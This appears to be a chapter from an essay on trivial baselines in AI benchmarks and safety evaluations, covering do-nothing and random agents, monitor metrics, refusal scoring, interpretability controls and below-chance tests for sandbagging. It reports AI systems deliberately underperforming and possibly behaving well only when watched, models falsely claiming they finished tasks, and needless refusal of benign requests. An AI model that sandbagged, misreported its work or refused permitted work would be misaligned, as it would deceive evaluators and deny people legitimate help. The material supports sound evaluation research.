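The do-nothing agent passes because some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking and declines, which leaves the database unchanged, and so does doing nothing. If the task doesn't require any text, the grading program can't distinguish a correct refusal from silence. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the whole database, which satisfies some of the text checks as well. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

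τ-bench also has a stricter measure, the probability that an agent passes a task in every one of k attempts. It makes the comparison worse for real agents, because their results vary and their scores fall as k rises. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way each time, so it stays at 38% for any k.

The grading program works properly on tasks that require a database change. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that altering one of the agent's database entries in a recorded conversation that had passed lowered the score from 1 to 0. It also found that 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%) accept an empty record, slightly below Zhu and colleagues' figure of 6%.

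According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released a new version with corrected tasks in March 2026 and now mark the original as outdated. Princeton University's agent leaderboard offers a reduced airline set, described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. It leaves out tasks with faults such as wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy and ambiguous instructions. These faults are different from the one that lets a do-nothing agent pass. That agent passed 19 of the original 50 tasks. Its score on the reduced set could be anywhere from 0 to 73%, depending on how many of those 19 were kept, and the agent would have to be rerun to find out.

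A benchmark should include impossible requests to test whether agents recognise them, even though removing them would stop agents from getting credit for doing nothing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has a better design, with 263 pairs of tasks that test whether agents know when not to act. A program checks the log for actions that change something, and a language model assesses what the agent told the user. An agent that does and says nothing would pass the first check on a forbidden request, but it should fail the second because it has explained nothing. Pairing also helps if an agent must get both tasks right, because an agent that always acts or never acts would then fail.

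### A random agent in psychology experiments

Some benchmarks give points for taking part. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has agents complete ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, as human volunteers do. Of the 100 points an agent can score, 15 are for completing the experiment, 35 are for accuracy, and 50 are for showing patterns that people show, such as making fewer errors when a task gets easier.

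As a baseline, Fernandez and colleagues ran a script that presses a random valid key on every trial, with ten runs per experiment. Its average score was 31.3. About half of that comes from completion, because the script always finishes. No language model matched it on completion, and of 400 sessions with four inexpensive models, only 167 passed all the completion checks. Most failures occurred because the model incorrectly reported that it had finished. The rest of the script's score comes mainly from partial credit. A pattern in the right direction earns half marks even if it isn't statistically significant, and random key presses often produce one.

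An earlier run of the random agent had passed four checks too easily, so the researchers changed or dropped them. One, in a repeated game, had only required the agent to cooperate at least sometimes, which random play will do. It now requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated. The other three were in a game about combining elements to discover new ones, where the researchers made two checks stricter and dropped the third. In the final version, the random agent passes each check in fewer than half of its sessions.

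Comparing the models with a random agent also revealed a failure that the raw scores would have hidden. In a foraging experiment, participants gather rewards from a patch and decide when to leave for a new one. All four models scored 25 to 30, below the random agent's 32.6. They chose to stay on 96% of decisions, which is close to a constant answer.

A random agent isn't always the strongest trivial baseline. In CogArena's memory experiment, participants say whether they have seen a picture before. An agent that always answered "no" would never mistake a new picture for an old one, so it would pass the check for few false alarms. The random agent passed that check in only one session out of ten. The constant agent would fail the other checks, but running a few constant agents as well would show whether any beats the random one overall.

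### Rescaling a score by its floor

The general skill score can also use the floor as its baseline, which rescales a reported score s with floor f to (s − f)/(1 − f). If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with probability f of being right, its expected score is k + (1 − k)f, which rescales to k. A model that gets 62.5% on four-choice questions and one that gets 75% on yes/no questions both have a rescaled score of 50%.

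| System | Reported score | Floor | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BedBench, people | 70.0 | 36.7 | 53 |
| BedBench, best model | 51.5 | 36.7 | 23 |
| CogArena, best of the four models | 58.6 | 31.3 | 40 |
| CogArena, worst of the four models | 26.4 | 31.3 | −7 |
| τ-bench airline, GPT-4o agent | 35 | 38 | −5 |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6-astra, images | 55.6 | 2.4 | 55 |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6-astra, videos | 51.1 | 11.7 | 45 |

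*(Percentages, except CogArena's scores, which are out of 100. The floors are the best constant, the random agent, the do-nothing agent and the same model without images or videos.)*

Rescaling doesn't change the order of models with the same floor on one benchmark, but it changes how large the differences look. On BedBench, the best model's raw score is about three quarters of the human score, while its rescaled score is less than half. Rescaling also matters when comparing or averaging scores with different floors. GPT-6-astra's raw score is 4.5 points lower on videos than on images, but it answers more of the video questions correctly without seeing the input, and the rescaled difference is about 10 points.

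The formula assumes that the model gets every question that the trivial rule gets. This is reasonable for guessing but not for a do-nothing agent, which always passes the same tasks. Suppose a real agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks. Its rescaled score is (60 − 38)/62, or 35%, the same as passing 11 of the 31 tasks that the do-nothing agent fails. That is correct if the agent also passed the other 19. But if it wrongly granted ten forbidden requests among those 19, it passed 21 of the 31, or 68%. The GPT-4o agent's negative score shows that real agents do fail some of the 19, because an agent that passed them all would have scored at least 38% before rescaling. It is better to report the two groups of tasks separately, since one tests whether the agent can do the work and the other tests whether it holds back when it should.

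A floor based on the model's own blind score needs similar care. When rescaled this way, the VSI-Bench score of the video model that trained on template questions rose 7 points, from 15% to 22%, while its raw score rose 20 points. The rescaled score measures how much of the result depends on seeing the videos, but the model may have used them even on questions it could have answered without them.

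If the floor comes from a random agent, it has its own sampling error, and a model that scores a few points above it may have done so by chance. The exact tests described earlier can check for this.

### What a benchmark should publish

Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks, which says that designers should report the results of trivial agents and compare AI systems with a non-AI baseline, such as people. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found shortcomings in the reporting of all ten. They credited GAIA, a test of general assistants, for including a search engine, which counts as a trivial agent. SWE-Lancer, MLE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and KernelBench reported no trivial agents.

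The cases above suggest a somewhat longer list.

| Result to publish | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Best constant answer, and best fixed position for multiple choice | Some answers are much more common than others |
| Random agent, over many runs | The scoring gives points for taking part |
| Do-nothing agent, and one that outputs everything it can find | Silence or a flood of text passes some tasks |
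| Scores with each part of the input removed, before and after training on the other questions | The model doesn't need the picture, or doesn't need the question |
| Reference solution for every task | Some tasks are impossible to pass |
| Results for each task, for models and baselines | The overall score mixes different abilities |

The reference solution helps detect the opposite error, in which a benchmark underrates good systems. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. A reference solution that once passed every task would have started to fail, alerting the maintainers.

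Designers of visual benchmarks usually create a trivial baseline by removing the picture, but they can also remove the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Polish language and images, does both. In the second test, the model has to choose an answer after seeing only the image and the answer options.

Computing time is rarely a good reason to leave these results out. Random and do-nothing agents don't need a language model, and Brown and colleagues trained the blind model on all 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench in 36 minutes on one GPU. The results need updating whenever the tasks or scoring code change. Fernandez and colleagues reran the random agent after they changed the checks, scored it with the same code as the models, and show its score next to the models' scores on the public leaderboard.

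## Trivial baselines in safety evaluations

Many safety tests count only the harmful things an AI system does, so a system can get a perfect score by being useless. A chatbot that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one. A monitor, a model that reads another system's actions and flags the dangerous ones, catches every dangerous action if it flags everything. In capability benchmarks, an agent that does nothing passes only the tasks where the right response is to take no action, but some safety benchmarks consist entirely of such tasks.

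### The R-Judge audit

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 language models. One of these, R-Judge, tests models as monitors by having them read records of what an agent did and classify each as safe or unsafe. Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe.

R-Judge's headline metric is F1. Precision is the share of flagged records that really are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

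F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share p of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690

If a share p of the records is unsafe, a rule that flags a random share q of them has a precision of p and a recall of q, so its F1 is about 2pq/(p + q). F1 rises with q, so "always unsafe" scores highest among rules that ignore the records' content. It scored higher than five of the 21 models that gave enough usable answers. Their scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

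| | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 96% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

*(The first column and most F1 values follow from Wang and colleagues' rounded figures for the other measures.)*

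Llama 3.1 8B flags almost every record and gets the same F1 as o3-mini, which seldom raises a false alarm. Balanced accuracy separates them clearly, because any constant answer scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues write that all five models that score below the constant baseline distinguish safe from unsafe records. But one of the five, Claude 3 Haiku, hardly does, since it flags 62% of the unsafe records and 60% of the safe ones.

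The baseline for F1 also depends on the share of unsafe records. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe, and 0.18 if 10% were. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, but like the closely related Peirce score for tornado warnings, it can be high despite many false alarms when danger is rare. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe actions and flags 5% of safe ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.925, but it raises about 55 false alarms for every unsafe action it catches, and its F1 is only 0.03.

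### Is it safety or ability?

The choice of metric also affects whether safety seems to follow from general ability. Wang and colleagues measured ability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, and calculated rank correlations across 20 models. R-Judge's F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU and 0.62 with GPQA, and its balanced accuracy at 0.71 and 0.49. Specificity, the share of safe records a model correctly labels safe, correlated at only 0.16 and 0.07. However, using specificity doesn't solve the problem, because a rule that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score on it.

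On two of the other benchmarks, a model can score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, and the audit's safety score is one minus the share of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.89, of the 18 models that completed all three of the larger benchmarks, although it was among the weakest on GPQA. It may have refused often, or it may have tried the tasks and failed, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. If it tried and failed, a more capable version with the same tendencies would be more dangerous.

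InjecAgent tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid reply on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those replies. Counting the invalid replies as safe would raise the resistance rate to 74%, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12%.

Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety with seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across the 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

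The strongest correlation, 0.72 after adjusting for ability, was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by known tricks. Both tests score harmful compliance, so the correlation is evidence that AgentHarm measures that behaviour, but it is little evidence about safety in general.

The result for the constant answer follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on which models the audit covered. The correlations are much less certain. They come from about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, each run once per benchmark. With 18 models, a true correlation must be about 0.62 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wang and colleagues also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

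### Always refusing

HarmBench, a common test of refusals, contains only harmful requests, so a model that always refuses gets 100%. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, add benign requests and use a two-sided score:

balanced score = (R_h + 100 − R_b) / 2

Here R_h and R_b are the percentages of harmful and benign requests that the model refuses. A model that always refuses has 100 for both and scores 50. A model that never refuses also scores 50, as does one that refuses 30% of requests at random, because the two rates cancel whenever they are equal. The formula is balanced accuracy applied to refusals.

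Jeong and colleagues used the balanced score to compare 11 ways of merging specialised versions of a language model into one. On Gemma-2-9B, the method that refused the most harmful requests (66.6%) also refused the most benign ones (19.3%), and its balanced score of 73.6 tied for the lowest. The highest was 76.8, and some methods' scores varied between runs by more than that difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method that refused the most benign requests (16.3%) still had the second-highest balanced score, 79.6, because it also refused 75.6% of the harmful ones. The score therefore penalises indiscriminate refusal without penalising caution in itself.

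Some defences come close to refusing everything. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that, with one such defence, attacks succeeded 5.46% of the time but the model refused 75.96% of benign requests. Those two error rates average 40.7%. A model that always refused would average 50%, and a perfect model 0%. A model that words every refusal the same way can still distinguish unsafe requests from benign ones. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give one fixed refusal turned down 76.0% of unsafe requests and 9.2% of benign ones.

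The benign requests have to resemble the harmful ones. If all of them were about cooking, a filter that refused any message containing the word "kill" would score well. XSTest, the set behind the last two figures, pairs 200 unsafe requests with 250 benign ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Every model that Wang and colleagues tested on it refused at least 83% of the unsafe requests, so that half of the test barely distinguished them. Refusals of benign requests ranged from 0% to 60%. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60%, so its balanced score can be at most 70.

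A rate of needless refusal is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that the Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of the benign requests in OR-Bench. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation between XSTest results and its own measure of needless refusal. On SSP-Bench's own tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the benign requests.

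*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) pairs each adversarial task for agents with a "safe twin", a closely matched task that the rules allow.

| Agent | Adversarial tasks ending in a violation | Safe twins completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% |

A ranking by violations alone would put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, which completes far more of the permitted work. Mistral Large 3 does badly on both violations and permitted work, so caution and usefulness don't always trade off.

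Asif and colleagues also give each agent an overall score. For all 13 agents, it is within a point of the harmonic mean of the percentage of adversarial tasks without a violation and the percentage of benign tasks completed. An agent that refuses every task would get 0 on a harmonic mean but 50 on an arithmetic mean, so readers need to know which average a score uses to combine safety and task completion.

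### What equal weights assume

The balanced score gives equal weight to the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals, not to individual errors. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, there are 999 benign requests for each harmful one, so the score treats a single harmful answer as being as bad as 999 needless refusals. That ratio may be too high for rude jokes, but it may be too low for nerve agents, because helping somebody make one is far worse than refusing to help with chemistry homework.

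An evaluator who knows the costs can choose a weight w between 0 and 1:

weighted score = w × R_h + (1 − w) × (100 − R_b)

Always refusing scores 100w and never refusing scores 100(1 − w), so the trivial baseline is the higher of the two. Jeong and colleagues' merged Llama model, which refuses 75.6% of harmful requests and 16.3% of benign ones, beats always refusing only if w is below 0.77. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a w of 0.77 corresponds to treating a harmful answer as about 3,400 times as bad as a needless refusal.

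Beyond that point, an operator with only this model would do better to refuse everything, even though the model can plainly tell harmful requests from benign ones. Like Finley's tornado forecasts, it scores worse than always giving the same answer but is not degenerate. Equal weights are suitable for testing whether a model can distinguish the two kinds of request at all. When the question is whether to deploy the model, the evaluator has to defend a particular weight or publish both refusal rates so that readers can apply their own.

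### Weak references in interpretability

Developers would like to check a model's safety by looking inside it for signs of problems such as deception. Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

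To test an autoencoder, researchers replace the original activations with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual score, which can be rearranged as

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstructed) / (L_deleted − L_original)

where L is the language model's loss in each condition, and "deleted" means that every activation at that point in the network is set to zero. This is a skill score with deletion as its baseline.

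Deleting the activations is a very weak baseline because it ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% against this baseline, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Replacing the activations with their average would be a more demanding baseline. Explained variance, another common score for autoencoders, already uses the average as its zero point.

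A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. The autoencoders had learned mainly the most frequent features.

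Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that can't fully learn them. One baseline keeps the direction of every feature at its random starting value, and another uses a random pattern of inputs to activate each feature. A "soft-frozen" version lets the directions move only within a limited angle of their starting values. The table compares fully trained autoencoders with these partly random ones.

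| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Can a language model describe when a feature is active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Does one feature identify a given concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Does changing features edit one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on the second and third tests. Measured from there, the random baselines achieve 93% and 86% of what full training does.

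The closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which isn't really trivial. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still gain a perpendicular component of 0.6, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The stricter baselines lag further behind on some tests. With completely random directions, explained variance falls to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. On the concept test, though, random directions and full training both scored 0.70 in one setting. When a dictionary has more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

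A different baseline randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on feature interpretability and reconstruction as those for trained networks.

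### Probes and their controls

Linear probes have the same weakness. A probe might accurately predict a sentence's sentiment from a trained network's activations, but a network with random weights also preserves much of the information in its input, and a probe can use that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that, on 300 film reviews, a probe predicted sentiment better than chance from the activations of a randomised version of the language model BERT. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

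Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some false findings, but it can't help when an effect is large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network and using the result as the null hypothesis. For probes, this eliminated some effects and made others much smaller.

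Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test the probe. The evaluator gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains the probe to predict it. A high score shows that the probe can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". A probe with 90% on the real task and 80% on the control is less convincing than one with 85% and 50%.

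A selective probe on a trained network can still find information that the network never uses. To test for use, the evaluator has to remove the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

Probes can also serve as a simple baseline for more elaborate tools. If a sparse autoencoder's features are useful, a classifier built on them should outperform an ordinary probe on the raw activations, at least on some tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) makes this comparison on many datasets, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it as evidence that autoencoders often fail to generalise.

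### Scores below chance

An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability hopes for a score near chance. A model that has the ability could produce such a score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it deliberately chooses too many wrong answers, it may score below chance. That suggests it knows the right answers, because a model that doesn't know them can't reliably avoid them.

Neuropsychologists have long used this principle to detect feigned impairment. In a symptom validity test, a person who claims to have lost their memory sees a series of items and later has to pick each one from a pair. With no memory at all, they should get about half right. The evaluator then applies the exact binomial test described earlier to the lower tail. With n questions and a chance c of guessing each one, the p-value for k right answers is

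P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) × cʲ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

On 100 two-choice questions, 41 or fewer right answers give a p-value of 0.044 or less against random guessing. The test works best when each question has few options. At the 5% level, it needs only five two-choice questions to detect someone who knows every answer and always avoids it, but 29 questions if each has ten options.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small language models, using ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, and instructed the models to underperform deliberately. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance level of 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

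Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favoring certain answer positions, choosing E or F on 58% of the questions regardless of content. The entropy of its answers fell from 98% to 79% of the maximum, and its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E. The model had moved partway towards giving the same answer every time, which would score near chance rather than below it.

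When given the more specific instruction to pick the least likely answer, Qwen and Phi scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. Four of the eight scores are low enough to pass the study's strict threshold, though only about 167 questions per subject used this instruction. So the two models could avoid right answers, but didn't do so when told to do badly.

The test rarely gives a false alarm but misses most pretenders, and Cacioli notes that this is true of people as well. A score below chance also doesn't prove that a model intended to deceive. The misleading speech clips in the previous section, for example, fooled models into scoring far below chance. Such a score shows that the answers are inversely related to the truth, and the evaluator has to find out why.

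Checking for a change in the answer positions the model favoured would have exposed Llama-3-8B's sandbagging at once. Cacioli kept the options in their original order, so the pattern might have come from the questions, but a follow-up that shuffled them, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), still found a preference for certain positions. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues for running such checks before interpreting a score, as clinicians check whether a patient answered a questionnaire seriously before reading the results. In all these studies, the models were told to do badly, and a capable model that did badly for its own reasons might use a subtler method.

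### When the model may react to the test

Much of forecasting practice carries over to safety evaluations unchanged. Evaluators can calculate which constant prediction scores best on the metric, score the model and the baseline on the same cases, use paired tests, correct for the number of comparisons, and check that a random or inactive system gets the score it should. These steps don't require the model to cooperate, because they test the benchmark and the arithmetic.

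Forecasters also assume that a method will work in use as it did in the test if the conditions are similar. This assumption may fail for a language model, which may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas neither the weather nor a regression changes in response to being scored. Cacioli cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some models strategically underperformed without being told to. A larger test doesn't solve this problem, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the model's behaviour in the test.

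Proper scoring rules become ineffective for a similar reason. They reward forecasters for reporting honest probabilities, but the reward only motivates forecasters who want a good score.

Unlike ordinary forecasting, safety evaluations give stronger evidence when they find a danger than when they find none. A model that clearly beats the baseline on a test of a dangerous ability almost certainly has the ability, unless it had already seen the answers, but one that does no better than guessing may lack the ability or be hiding it. In tests of behaviour, a harmful act is good evidence of a problem, while a model that commits none may behave well only when observed.

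An evaluator can use the model as its own baseline by giving it the same cases with and without signs that they belong to a test, then applying a paired statistical test to the difference. This detects only reactions to the signs that the evaluator thought of. The evaluator can also add random noise to the network's internal workings. Noise would normally make a model worse, but Cacioli cites work by Tice and colleagues in which it recovered abilities that models had been hiding. Checks on answer positions need an honest run for comparison, which a model that always underperforms never provides. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both an ignorant model's accuracy and its spread of answers, in which case no comparison of its answers with a trivial baseline would expose it.
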